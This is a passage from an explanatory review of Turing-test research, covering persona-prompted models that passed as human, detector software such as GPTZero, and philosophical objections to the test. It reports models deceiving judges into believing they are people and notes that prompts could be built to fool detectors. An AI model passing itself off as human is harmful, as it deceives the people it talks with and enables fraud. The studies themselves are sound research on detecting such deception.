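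This procedure partly answers the objection that the San Diego researchers, not the models, had worked out how to fool people, because ChatGPT 5.2 produced a character much like theirs from a one-paragraph request. But it may have learned how to do this from published accounts of earlier tests, and the researchers still had to ask it for a prompt. They also did not run the model without a prompt, so it isn't clear whether it needed a persona.

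The researchers added one instruction, which told the model to make each answer about as long as the human witness's. Without this instruction, judges might have recognised the machine by the length of its answers alone, but it also gave the model information about its rival that no human imitator would have. Segersven and Henttonen say the effect on the result is unclear.

### The identification ratio

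Sociologists who study how well people can pass as members of a group use a score called the identification ratio:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided).

It runs from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to 1, when every verdict is right, and guessing gives 0 on average. Segersven and Henttonen counted a verdict as undecided if the judge gave it the lowest confidence rating. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were incorrect and 3 were undecided, so the ratio was

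(17 − 16) / (17 + 16 + 3) = 1/36 ≈ 0.03.

Adding 1 to the ratio and halving the result gives the judges' accuracy, with undecided verdicts split evenly between right and wrong. Here the accuracy was about 51%, so the machine's win rate was about 49%. The ratio was 0.95 for the Canterbury judges against GPT-4 Turbo and about −0.46 for the San Diego judges against GPT-4.5 with the persona.

The ratio gives a machine no credit for undecided verdicts. Under Warwick and Shah's 2014 scoring, which gave a point for each one, ChatGPT 5.2 would have scored 19 out of 36, or 53%.

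Segersven and Henttonen preregistered the prediction that judges would beat chance, and they counted a ratio not significantly different from 0 as a pass. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, which corresponds to an accuracy between 35% and 68%. This rules out anything like Canterbury's 97%, but it does not show that the judges were guessing. If their true accuracy had been 65%, a test of this size would have failed to distinguish it from chance about half the time.

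### How spoken Finnish misled the judges

Segersven and Henttonen sorted the judges' 178 question-by-question verdicts according to the reason given.

| Basis of the verdict | Verdicts | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Memories, feelings, tastes and other signs of a self | 73 | 0.14 |
| Wording, grammar, slang or typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| What AI can and can't do | 24 | 0.29 |
| Access to the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
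| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Half the judges began with language, which was the worst guide. Judges mentioned *puhekieli*, colloquial Finnish, in 23 verdicts and always treated it as a sign of a person. Of these verdicts, 2 were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided.

One judge asked both witnesses what advice they would give their 10-year-old selves. One replied, in casual Finnish with a missing comma, not to worry so much about what others thought. The other wrote, in more standard Finnish, to start exercising earlier and buy Bitcoin as soon as they turned 18. The judge picked the first witness because of the spelling and word forms. Segersven and Henttonen use this exchange to illustrate how the strategy misled people.

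Judges who relied on this cue did worse than chance, probably because the model had been prompted to write casually, while the human witnesses had no instructions about how to write. The registered participants were 37 on average, and many people write fairly correctly when they answer questions for a university study.

But the judges would still have done poorly if they had ignored the cue. Of the other 155 verdicts, 64 were right, 55 wrong and 36 undecided, a ratio of only 0.06. The figures for each strategy also depend on how the researchers classified the judges' reasons. Working separately, they classified the reasons for 39% of the verdicts differently, and they settled those by discussion.

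In imitation games between people, judges have consistently been most accurate when they relied on language, because outsiders rarely master a group's way of speaking. The Finnish judges also relied on language, a method that works against human impostors. Those among them who asked about memories and feelings did somewhat better but were less confident in their final verdicts, perhaps because a plausible childhood memory is harder to assess than a punctuation error.

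### Rock climbers

Judges did better in an earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven published with Ilkka Arminen in 2025. According to Segersven and Henttonen, the language model got the facts of the sport right and used its slang fluently, but could not talk convincingly about bodily experiences such as fear, or about the discipline of training.

This seems to conflict with the San Diego results, where asking about human experience was one of the least effective ways to find the machine. In the Finnish test, too, judges gained nothing from questions about the physical world, although they based only 14 verdicts on them. The climbers' advantage was probably their shared expertise. Anyone can write a plausible sentence about being afraid, and a judge who has never climbed would accept it. A climber knows what people fear on a wall and how they talk about it afterwards, so they can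 notice when an answer is too general.

Segersven and Henttonen therefore treat the test as a measure of whether a machine can convince members of a particular social world that it is one of them. They argue that the result depends on the model's knowledge of that world, the prompt, the knowledge that judges and human witnesses share, and the judges' ideas about what AI can do. The Finnish judges had an outdated idea of how well a model could write their language.

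The climbing test does not show that models cannot convincingly describe bodily experience, because it used a model older than ChatGPT 5.2 and written accounts of climbing are plentiful. Repeating it with a newer model and a role prompt would show whether the climbers' questions still expose the model.

### Software that compares transcripts

In 1996 Stuart Watt proposed an inverted Turing test, in which a machine acts as the judge. He thought that if the machine could tell people from machines as well as a human judge can, it would show something like a human understanding of other minds.

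*Inverse Turing Bench*, whose authors include Jones, applies this idea to its 557 pairs of San Diego conversations. The software reads both transcripts and must pick the one with the human witness. It cannot ask questions and has only the answers to the original judge's questions. The table compares two language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the people who judged the same games live.

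| Judge | Right when the machine had no persona | Right when it had the persona | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% | 76% |
| People in the original games | 69% | 40% | 55% |

The persona reduced the two models' accuracy by about 36 points each, compared with 29 for the people. The models still did better than chance, while the people did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only slightly higher when it reasoned at length before answering (77.9%) than when it did not (77.6%).

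GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, was the most accurate, at 89%. Language models tend to choose likely words, so detectors of this kind look for text that is too predictable for a person. The persona made no clear difference to GPTZero's accuracy, so the slang and short answers evidently did not hide this predictability.

GPTZero identified the person in only 59% of games with ELIZA, whose replies come from Weizenbaum's rules rather than word probabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 got all of these games right, presumably because ELIZA's habit of turning questions back is obvious to anyone who follows the conversation. Another statistical detector, the open-source DetectGPT, scored 46% on chat, about what guessing would give.

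The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human judges, who had five minutes and had to type questions in two windows, while the software worked from complete transcripts. The best software was also newer than GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, so its training data may have included text from those models. Whether it would do as well against a model of its own generation is unknown.

GPTZero was right 77% of the time when it labelled conversations one at a time, and 89% of the time when it compared two and picked the more human one. The text was the same in both cases, and neither time pressure nor better questioning could affect GPTZero's results, so the comparison alone raised its accuracy by about 12 points. This supports the suspicion that scoring accounts for part of the gain in Rahimov and colleagues' enhanced test.

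### A very large set of short tests

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In most of the tests, unlike in Turing's game, a judge saw one finished piece of work, such as a conversation or a photo caption, and said whether a person or a machine had produced it. According to the preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, most of the AI judges were support vector machines, a fairly simple method that learns where to draw a line between two groups of examples. For the language tasks, another program first turned the text into lists of numbers that reflect its meaning.

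| Task | People right about human work | People right about machine work | Software right about human work | Software right about machine work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 65% | 67% |
| Captions for photographs | 67% | 46% | 72% | 83% |
| Naming three objects in an image | 53% | 63% | 90% | 72% |
| Eye movements over an image | 63% | 50% | 79% | 80% |

In conversation, human judges were right 57% of the time on average and the software 66%, even though the software saw only single sentences and the human judges saw the whole exchange. The human judges did better than the software only when the task was naming the main colour of an image.

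The human judges and the software used different cues. BlenderBot, an older chatbot, fooled the human judges most often. When it talked to another AI, they called it human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for people talking to each other. But the software detected BlenderBot more easily than any other model.

The software also learned from thousands of labelled examples, while most human judges received none. When Zhang and colleagues gave both the same small number of examples, people and software judged conversations about equally well, and people judged captions better. The software was also slightly worse than people at judging conversations with models it had not been trained on. Anyone who relies on such a detector has to keep retraining it as new models appear.

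Telling the human judges after each trial whether they had been right produced a small improvement that was not statistically significant. Thirty-three AI experts recognised machine answers more often than other people did, but were no better at recognising human ones. The San Diego surveys had found no consistent benefit from self-rated knowledge of AI, so expertise may help judges more than familiarity does.

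Zhang and colleagues also ran live three-party games on a phone app, and the results were very different. Judges who could ask their own questions were right every time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was given an invented personal profile but sometimes replied that it was an AI program instead of answering. The judges made no mistakes even when the human witnesses tried to sound like machines. Against Llama-3-70B with its safeguards switched off, 28 judges made some mistakes over 188 trials, but they became more accurate as the conversations grew longer. These games suggest that letting judges ask their own questions is very effective against a model that still behaves like an assistant, and less effective against one that does not.

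### Software that asks the questions

Language models have been much worse at questioning witnesses than at comparing transcripts. Researchers at Université Paris Cité had seven models interview hidden witnesses, with up to ten questions each. The witnesses were 20 volunteers and the same seven models. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of all 238 interviews.

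| Witness | Interviews | Interviewer said "human" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 140 | 123 (88%) |
| Models told briefly to act human | 49 | 46 (94%) |
| Models with a detailed persona | 49 | 49 (100%) |

The persona was a 21-year-old runner who played jazz trumpet and made typing errors, according to the Russian business site Инк. Interviewers had caught three models by their tidy, structured answers. The persona removed this clue and cut the average answer to 39 words, close to the volunteers' 38.

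The interviewers called almost every witness human, so the 88% for people does not show that they judged well. They were right in only 126 of 238 interviews, or 53%, whereas answering "human" every time would have been right in 59%. The persona can't explain much of the models' success either, because models with the brief instruction had already fooled the interviewers in 46 of 49 cases.

The interviewers included ChatGPT 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are older than the models that did well on *Inverse Turing Bench*. The interviewers also questioned one witness at a time, while the models there compared two. Having the newer models interview two witnesses live would show which of these differences matters more.

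### Defences against a persona

A second witness makes judges more accurate, but a persona still lowers their accuracy. In Rahimov and colleagues' experiment, the persona lowered accuracy by 24 points when judges met the model alone and by 22 points when they also met a person. There were so few games that either drop could be anything from about 4 points to more than 40, but there is no sign that comparing two witnesses helped judges see through the persona in particular.

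Teaching judges to distrust slang would probably work only for a while. The Finnish judges would have done better if they had treated colloquial language as a sign of the machine, but a researcher could then change one line of the prompt to make the model write correctly. Judges who followed this rule would also mistake more young people for machines. The climbers' approach may last longer, because it relies on things that the judge and the human witness both know well and few people have written down. But it is less practical, since the judge has to find a subject they share with a stranger.

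Software that measures word probabilities has an advantage over human judges and over language models that read for meaning, because it doesn't depend on how convincing the character is. GPTZero's failure with ELIZA suggests combining it with a judge that follows the conversation. So far, the evidence that such software works against personas comes from one character, played by two models in one set of transcripts. Someone who knew that a detector would be used could design the prompt to fool the detector instead of a person, which *Inverse Turing Bench* did not test.

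The experiments with human judges used models ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to ChatGPT 5.2, and none varied the bonus, the time or the number of witnesses separately. One can't rank these defences by comparing 71% accuracy in the enhanced test with 51% in the Finnish one, because the enhanced test's weaker model alone might explain its higher score. The most useful next step would be to repeat the enhanced test with ChatGPT 5.2 and its own role prompt, and to pay only half the judges for being right.

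## What a verdict of "human" is evidence of

A judge who calls a machine human has made a mistake, and people draw very different conclusions about the machine from that mistake. Turing thought that a machine that caused enough of these mistakes deserved credit for intelligence. A more modest conclusion is that the machine behaves like a person. The machine may also just fit the judge's ideas about people and machines, or be good at deceiving. Some of these conclusions can be true without the others. ELIZA won 23% of its five-minute games in San Diego, although it had no intelligence and no aim of deceiving anyone. A very intelligent machine that never lied would lose as soon as a judge asked whether it was a machine.

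### Turing's inference

Shieber (2004) compares the reasoning behind the test to measuring a metre. To find out whether something is a metre long, one compares it with an object one takes to be a metre long. If the two are indistinguishable in length, the first is a metre long too. The Turing test applies the same method to intelligence, with a person as the standard.

The method works only if the comparison is precise enough and is of the right property. Two rods that look equally long from across a field may differ by several centimetres. The judges in San Diego could compare the witnesses' spelling or friendliness as well as their intelligence, and they asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games.

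Turing defended the test by arguing that people already judge one another by behaviour. *Turing Test* (2000), a history of the debate by Saygin, Cicekli and Akman, explains that anyone who insists that only the machine itself could know whether it thinks must say the same about other people. Turing called it a "polite convention" to assume that everyone thinks, and he wanted to extend it to machines.

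Turing drew no conclusion about machines that fail the game. He accepted that a machine might think in a way very different from a person's and so fail, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. But if a machine did play the game well, he wrote, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

How strong the evidence is depends on the test. Oppy and Dowe, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2021), read Turing as saying that success raises the probability of intelligence, and raises it more if the games are long and numerous and the judges are skilled. Bayes' rule expresses this idea:

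odds after the test = odds before × P(result if intelligent) / P(result if not intelligent).

Suppose that an intelligent machine would win half of its five-minute games and an unintelligent one would win 23%, like ELIZA. A single win then multiplies the odds of intelligence by 50/23, or about 2.2, which is very little. Fifty wins in 100 games multiply them by

(0.5/0.23)⁵⁰ × (0.5/0.77)⁵⁰ ≈ 30 million.

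The second figure is overwhelming, but only against the possibility that the machine is no better than ELIZA. If some other unintelligent machine could also win half of its games, the ratio would be 1, and no number of games would distinguish it from an intelligent one. The philosophers Keith Gunderson and Ned Block each tried to describe such a machine.

### Rock boxes and stored replies

Saygin and colleagues describe a game that Gunderson invented in 1964. The judge puts a foot through an opening in a wall and has to tell from the way someone steps on it whether that person is a man or a woman. Then a box with an electric eye takes the man's place and drops a rock on the foot. Gunderson said that even if judges were wrong as often as before, this would show only that a box of rocks can replace a person in this game, not that the box was imitating a person.

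Gunderson also described a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" but can demonstrate only that it picks up dust. Thinking covers many activities, and Gunderson regarded success in the imitation game as just one example.

John Stevenson replied in 1976 that a machine good at the imitation game would have an impressive range of abilities, because the judge may ask about anything. James Moor argued the same year that the game lets a judge test, directly or indirectly, nearly every activity that people count as evidence of thinking. These arguments defend the test well when the judge follows up each answer, as Turing's examiner does about the sonnet, but less well for the tests people have actually run, in which most judges made small talk.

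Gunderson also recalled the legend of John Henry, a railway worker who competed against a steam drill. The drill outlasted him, which showed that a machine without muscles could dig tunnels. The persona-prompted models' success may similarly mean that five minutes of small talk requires less intelligence than people had assumed.

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that could handle any question a judge might type.

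1. Its programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite.
2. They keep only the conversations in which one party's replies are all sensible.
3. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence.
4. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and continues in the same way.

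Block thought this machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had come up with every clever thing it typed. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and so plays brilliantly without thinking of any of the moves himself.

Even this machine would need a persona. Block expected the programmers to imagine a particular person with a particular history, and he suggested his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has put her in front of a teletype to answer silly questions. The stored conversations could not contain recent news, so in case a judge asked about it, the programmers could instead choose a Robinson Crusoe who had heard no news for 25 years.

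The usual reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. Oppy and Dowe cite a calculation by Drew McDermott that a table for 50 exchanges would need about 10²²²⟨⁷⁸ entries, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's example still refutes the claim that passing the test guarantees intelligence by definition, but it doesn't show that passing is poor evidence, because no real machine that passed could have worked this way. LLaMa, with 405 billion parameters, is far too small to hold a prepared reply to every possible conversation.

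Oppy and Dowe add that ruling out a giant table does not rule out every other way of simulating intelligence without having it. Block accepted that a machine with general methods of learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, but he could not say exactly what kind of processing was rich enough to count as intelligent. Judges who see only a language model's messages can't settle whether its processing is rich enough, because that depends on how the model works.

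Hanoch Ben-Yami disagreed with Block on a different point. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argued that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the process inside it, reveals its lack of intelligence. If he is right, Block's example gives no reason to look beyond the conversation.

### Questions about Flugly

The psychologist Robert French thought the test was too hard. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he argues that no computer could pass a rigorous version unless it had experienced the world as people do. He proposed "subcognitive" questions, which draw on associations people build up over a lifetime without noticing. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* (2001) gives the example of a judge asking a witness to rate "Flugly" from 1 to 10 as the name of a glamorous Hollywood actress, and then as the name of an accountant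 in a W. C. Fields film.

Before the test, the judge collects ratings from many people and averages them. The judge then decides that the witness whose ratings are further from these averages is the computer. Suppose people on average rate Flugly 2 for the actress and 8 for the accountant. A witness who answers 1 and 9 is off by a total of 2 points, and one who answers 6 and 5 is off by 7, so the judge calls the second a machine.

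An intelligent machine that had never seen a film could easily fail such a test. French concluded that the Turing test detects human habits of mind but reveals little about intelligence in general. P. H. Millar had similarly complained in 1973 that the game measures human intelligence, and said that we should let a Martian show its own kind of intelligence.

Peter Turney agreed that an intelligent machine could fail, but disagreed that a machine without a body would have to fail. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, he reported that simple statistics from a large collection of text could produce seemingly human answers. French's side replied that information about which words occur together was not enough. Language models now learn much more than that from text, so French's prediction looks less secure than it did in 2001. The San Diego games did not test this prediction, because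 the judges had no profile to compare the answers with.

Oppy and Dowe make a better reply on Turing's behalf, that a machine with a human, culturally shaped intelligence is still intelligent. French's argument therefore gives no reason to distrust a success, only a reason to ignore failures, which Turing had never counted as evidence anyway.

### Looking for a difference and not finding one

Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), criticize the test's experimental design. Psychology students learn early not to design a study that succeeds by finding no difference. In the Turing test, the judge looks for a difference between two witnesses, and the machine passes if the judge doesn't find one. A pass could mean that the machine is intelligent or that the judge didn't ask questions that were telling enough, and the rules don't specify how good the judge should be.

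Hayes and Ford take an example from the game between a man and a woman. The linguist Robin Lakoff had found that American women tended to distinguish crimson from scarlet, while men usually called both red. A judge who knew this could catch men whom other judges missed. Researchers may always find more such differences, so a player can never pass once and for all.

Statistics can answer part of the objection. When judges find no difference, a confidence interval puts an upper limit on any difference they could detect. In the 15-minute games, for example, the judges' true accuracy against LLaMa was probably no higher than 52%, and their success against ELIZA showed that they were trying. A win rate can rise gradually as programs improve, so Hayes and Ford's other complaint, that the game can register only complete success, applies only to a single verdict.

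Their point about the judge is harder to answer, because the 52% applies only to people like those who took part. Oppy and Dowe propose running many long games with expert judges. Jones and Bergen also suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, and letting judges practise with feedback. If such judges also failed, it would be much harder to blame their questions.

### The puzzle of a 73% win rate

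GPT-4.5's 73% win rate with the persona is not a null result, so this objection doesn't apply to it, but it raises another problem. If every verdict were reversed, the verdicts would pick the real person 73% of the time. Reversing them requires no extra information about the witnesses, so the original verdicts already contained a good deal of information about which witness was human, which means the judges noticed a difference but misread it.

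The same conclusion follows from symmetry. If the model's messages had varied in the same way as people's, swapping the two witnesses would have made no difference to the judges, and the model would have won half of its games. A win rate reliably above or below 50% therefore means that the model's messages, or perhaps their timing, differed from people's.

One can also measure the information in bits. If the judge picks the machine with probability *p*, and each witness is equally likely to be in either window, a verdict provides

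1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits about who is who. This is 0 when *p* is 50% and about 0.16 when it is either 73% or 27%. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 won 28% of its games against students, and Jones and Bergen counted this as a failure. By this measure, the persona made the model about as easy to distinguish from a person as that plain-prompt version, but in the opposite direction. LLaMa, which won 56% of its games, comes closer to being indistinguishable from people than GPT-4.5 does.

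The judges could not have used this during the game, because nobody had told them that their impressions were misleading. They would have needed the results to know that they should reverse their verdicts, and with a different persona, reversing them might be a mistake.

Rahimov and colleagues object that a rate above 50% is a sign of a badly run experiment. This objection is stronger here than against the two-party result for GPT-4, because a perfect copy of the human witness would win exactly half of its three-party games.

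Jones and Bergen reply that people also vary in how human they seem. If two real people competed as witnesses, judges might prefer one for their personality or way of expressing themselves. So a machine can win more than half of its games by seeming more human than most people, just as it might write better poetry than most people.

This is a good answer to the charge that the experiment must have been faulty. If judges always chose the more convincing witness, 27 people in 100 would win at least 73% of their games against other people. Real judges are less consistent, so fewer people would, but someone who won as often as GPT-4.5 might not be very unusual. However, this answer doesn't show that the model is indistinguishable from people in general, since an exceptionally charming person also differs from the average person in ways that judges notice. Researchers could find out how common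 such win rates are by running games between two people and making the judge call one of them the machine.

The same kind of game could provide the control that the San Diego study lacked, if one person were coached to play the introverted 19-year-old and the other were given no instructions. About 45 games would be enough to detect a 73% win rate nine times out of ten.

If the coached people won about 73% of the time, that would mean judges prefer this character, and GPT-4.5's lead would be no evidence that it was better than people at anything else. If they won only half the time, the persona probably helped the model by suppressing its assistant-like manner, which people don't have. That would explain how the model matched people, but not why it beat them.

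### Missing clues and missed clues

Judges may fail to tell a machine from a person because the text contains no clues or because they miss the clues it does contain. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these explanations. They used the Strange Stories test, in which people read a short scene involving something like irony or deception and explain what a character means or why the character acts that way. The researchers paired people's answers with answers from GPT-4 or GPT-5 to the same question. They kept only correct answers so that a failure to understand the story could not reveal the author.

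In total, 3,824 people each judged one pair of answers. Half had to pick the human's answer and half the AI's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also each judged the pairs that contained their own answers.

To find out whether the texts contained clues, Zhao and colleagues measured 12 features of each answer, such as its length, punctuation and typing errors. A simple classifier then predicted the author from the weighted differences between the two answers in each pair. It classified 98.3% of the pairs with GPT-4 correctly, and 92.5% of those with GPT-5. GPT-5's answers were therefore closer to people's than GPT-4's, but they still contained plenty of clues.

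The researchers scored the judges with *d*′ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory that separates the ability to tell two things apart from a preference for one response. A judge might, for example, favour whichever answer comes first. Let *H* be the share of "first" responses when the right answer comes first, and *F* the share of "first" responses when it comes second. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

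where *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A judge who can't tell the answers apart has a *d*′ of 0 however strong the preference for the first position.

For a judge with no such preference who is right with probability *p*, *H* is *p* and *F* is 1 − *p*, so *d*′ is 2*z*(*p*) and the share of correct choices is Φ(*d*′/2). Many studies that present two options together divide the difference *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) by √2 to get *d*′, but Zhao and colleagues describe *d*′ as the difference itself. A *d*′ of 0.77 corresponds to 65% correct by their definition and 71% by the other.

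| Judge | AI author | Asked to pick the AI's answer | Asked to pick the human's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 (75%) | 1.10 (71%) |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 (65%) | 0.27 (55%) |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 (65%) | −1.11 (29%) |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 (85%) | 2.01 (84%) |

The percentages are approximate. GPT-4 strongly preferred the first answer, which would bring its figures slightly closer to 50%. GPT-5's 85% is probably too low, because the researchers calculated *d*′ for each pair from only eight judgements and adjusted perfect scores. Even a judge who made no mistakes would have received a *d*′ of 2.56, or 90% by this conversion.

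People misjudged GPT-5's answers mostly because they missed clues. They were right 55% to 65% of the time about texts that a short list of measurements could separate in more than nine cases out of ten. They still gave substantial weight to length, which had distinguished GPT-4's answers but no longer distinguished GPT-5's. They made little use of punctuation and typing errors, which had become better clues. People who often used chatbots used these clues better when asked to find the AI's answer, but they had no advantage when asked to find the human's.

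GPT-4's result as a judge is a real example of the reversal argument. When asked to find the human's answer, it tended to choose the longer one, which was usually its own. Reversing its choices would have identified the human's answer about 70% of the time. It also tended to choose the longer answer when asked to find the AI's, which helped it choose correctly.

These were written answers to questions about short stories. The judges could not ask anything, and nobody had told the models to imitate people or given them a persona. The percentages therefore don't show how many clues GPT-4.5 left in its San Diego chats. The evidence that judges missed clues in those chats is the reversal argument and the success of software that read the same transcripts.

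A classifier's success proves that clues exist, but a classifier could also miss clues by measuring the wrong features, just as a judge could by asking the wrong questions. Hayes and Ford's objection to null results therefore applies to software as well.

### The judge's idea of a person

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness matches the judge's idea of a person, or how badly it matches the judge's idea of an AI, rather than measuring humanlikeness directly. This explains how a machine can be judged human more often than real people are, since the judge may be wrong about what people are like.

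The changing reactions to ELIZA's style support this view, because its way of answering hardly changed while people's expectations of machines did. In the 1960s, some people found its conversation quite human. By the time of the Loebner contests, Hayes and Ford report, the first hint of a resemblance to ELIZA was enough to expose a program. In San Diego, some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

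Zhao and colleagues measured how accurate such expectations are by comparing the weight judges gave each feature with its weight in the classifier. Their score runs from −1, when the judge's weights are the opposite of the classifier's, to 1, when they agree. People who had to find the human's answer scored 0.70 with GPT-4's texts and only 0.35 with GPT-5's, while GPT-5 as a judge scored 0.92. The Finnish judges who trusted colloquial language would presumably have scored below zero on that clue.

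People also did better when asked to find the AI's answer than when asked to find the human's, even though identifying one also identifies the other. This suggests that they had a clearer idea of how an AI writes than of how a person does. In most three-party tests, judges are asked to pick the human. They might be more accurate if asked to pick the machine.

Judges will nearly always choose the witness who better fits their expectations, so this explanation could fit any result, whether the machine won or lost. Researchers could test it by first asking judges what they expect of people and of machines, then using the answers to predict their verdicts. Jones and Bergen mostly inferred these expectations from the reasons judges gave after choosing.

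Likeness to a person still matters. People form their ideas of other people largely by meeting them, so those ideas are right about many things, and a witness who wrote nonsense would match almost no one's idea of a person. GPT-4.5 had to resemble a person in most respects before a mistake in the judges' ideas could give it an advantage.

### Deception and cheap tricks

Saygin and colleagues emphasise that Turing's game is about deception from the start, since the man and the machine both pretend to be a woman. Jones and Bergen call the test a direct measure of a model's ability to make people falsely believe it is a real person. Treating a verdict of "human" as evidence of this ability requires the fewest assumptions, because the verdict is a record of that false belief.

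A verdict of "human" is evidence that a program gave a judge a false belief, but it takes more evidence to show that the program is skilled at deception. ELIZA also gave some judges a false belief, though it could not detect what they believed or change its approach. A higher win rate and sensible answers to unexpected questions are better evidence of skill. Even then, part of the skill may belong to whoever wrote the persona prompt.

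Hayes and Ford think the game demands an unattractive kind of deception. A machine in a three-party test must persuade the judge that the other witness, a real person, is the machine. To do so, it has to hide any inhuman talents and attend constantly to the impression it makes. They conclude that the test would produce "an artificial con artist" rather than an artificial intelligence.

The test does reward deception, and it penalises honesty. Judges asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of the San Diego games, and a model that answered truthfully would have lost most of those. But a talent for deception does not rule out intelligence, since con artists need to understand what their victims expect.

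Critics who say that the models won by simple tricks accept that the judges were deceived but deny that it took much skill. Some tricks do not work when judges compare the machine with a real person. Typing errors may make a machine seem human when it is judged alone, but the person seems human too. If people make such errors just as often, the errors can at most keep the machine from seeming less human than the person.

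Even when judges compare a machine directly with a person, the machine can be chosen as the human by exaggerating a habit that judges associate with people. Suppose that people use slang in one conversation out of four and a machine uses it in all of them. Judges who choose whichever witness uses slang as the human, and guess if both do, will choose the machine in 87.5% of games.

The judges' reasons suggest that slang alone does not explain GPT-4.5's 73% win rate. Style accounted for 27% of the reasons in San Diego. If 27% of judges had relied on slang in this way and all the others had recognised the person, GPT-4.5 would have won only 24% of games, about the same as ELIZA. To reach 73%, it would have had to win about two thirds of the games that judges decided on other grounds.

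This estimate is rough because it relies on judges' own explanations of their choices. Zhao and colleagues checked such explanations against the features that predicted people's choices. On their scale from −1 to 1, the agreement was about 0.63 for judges of GPT-4's answers, which is fairly good but far from perfect. Some San Diego judges who reported only a feeling may have been responding to slang without realising it.

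For someone worried about fraud, it hardly matters whether the persona was a simple trick. Judges in a test know that one witness is a machine and are trying to find it, whereas people who chat with a stranger online usually aren't looking for one, so the same persona would probably deceive more of them in a conversation of the same length. Deceiving someone for weeks is a different task, and Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or several hours to find out how well models would do it.
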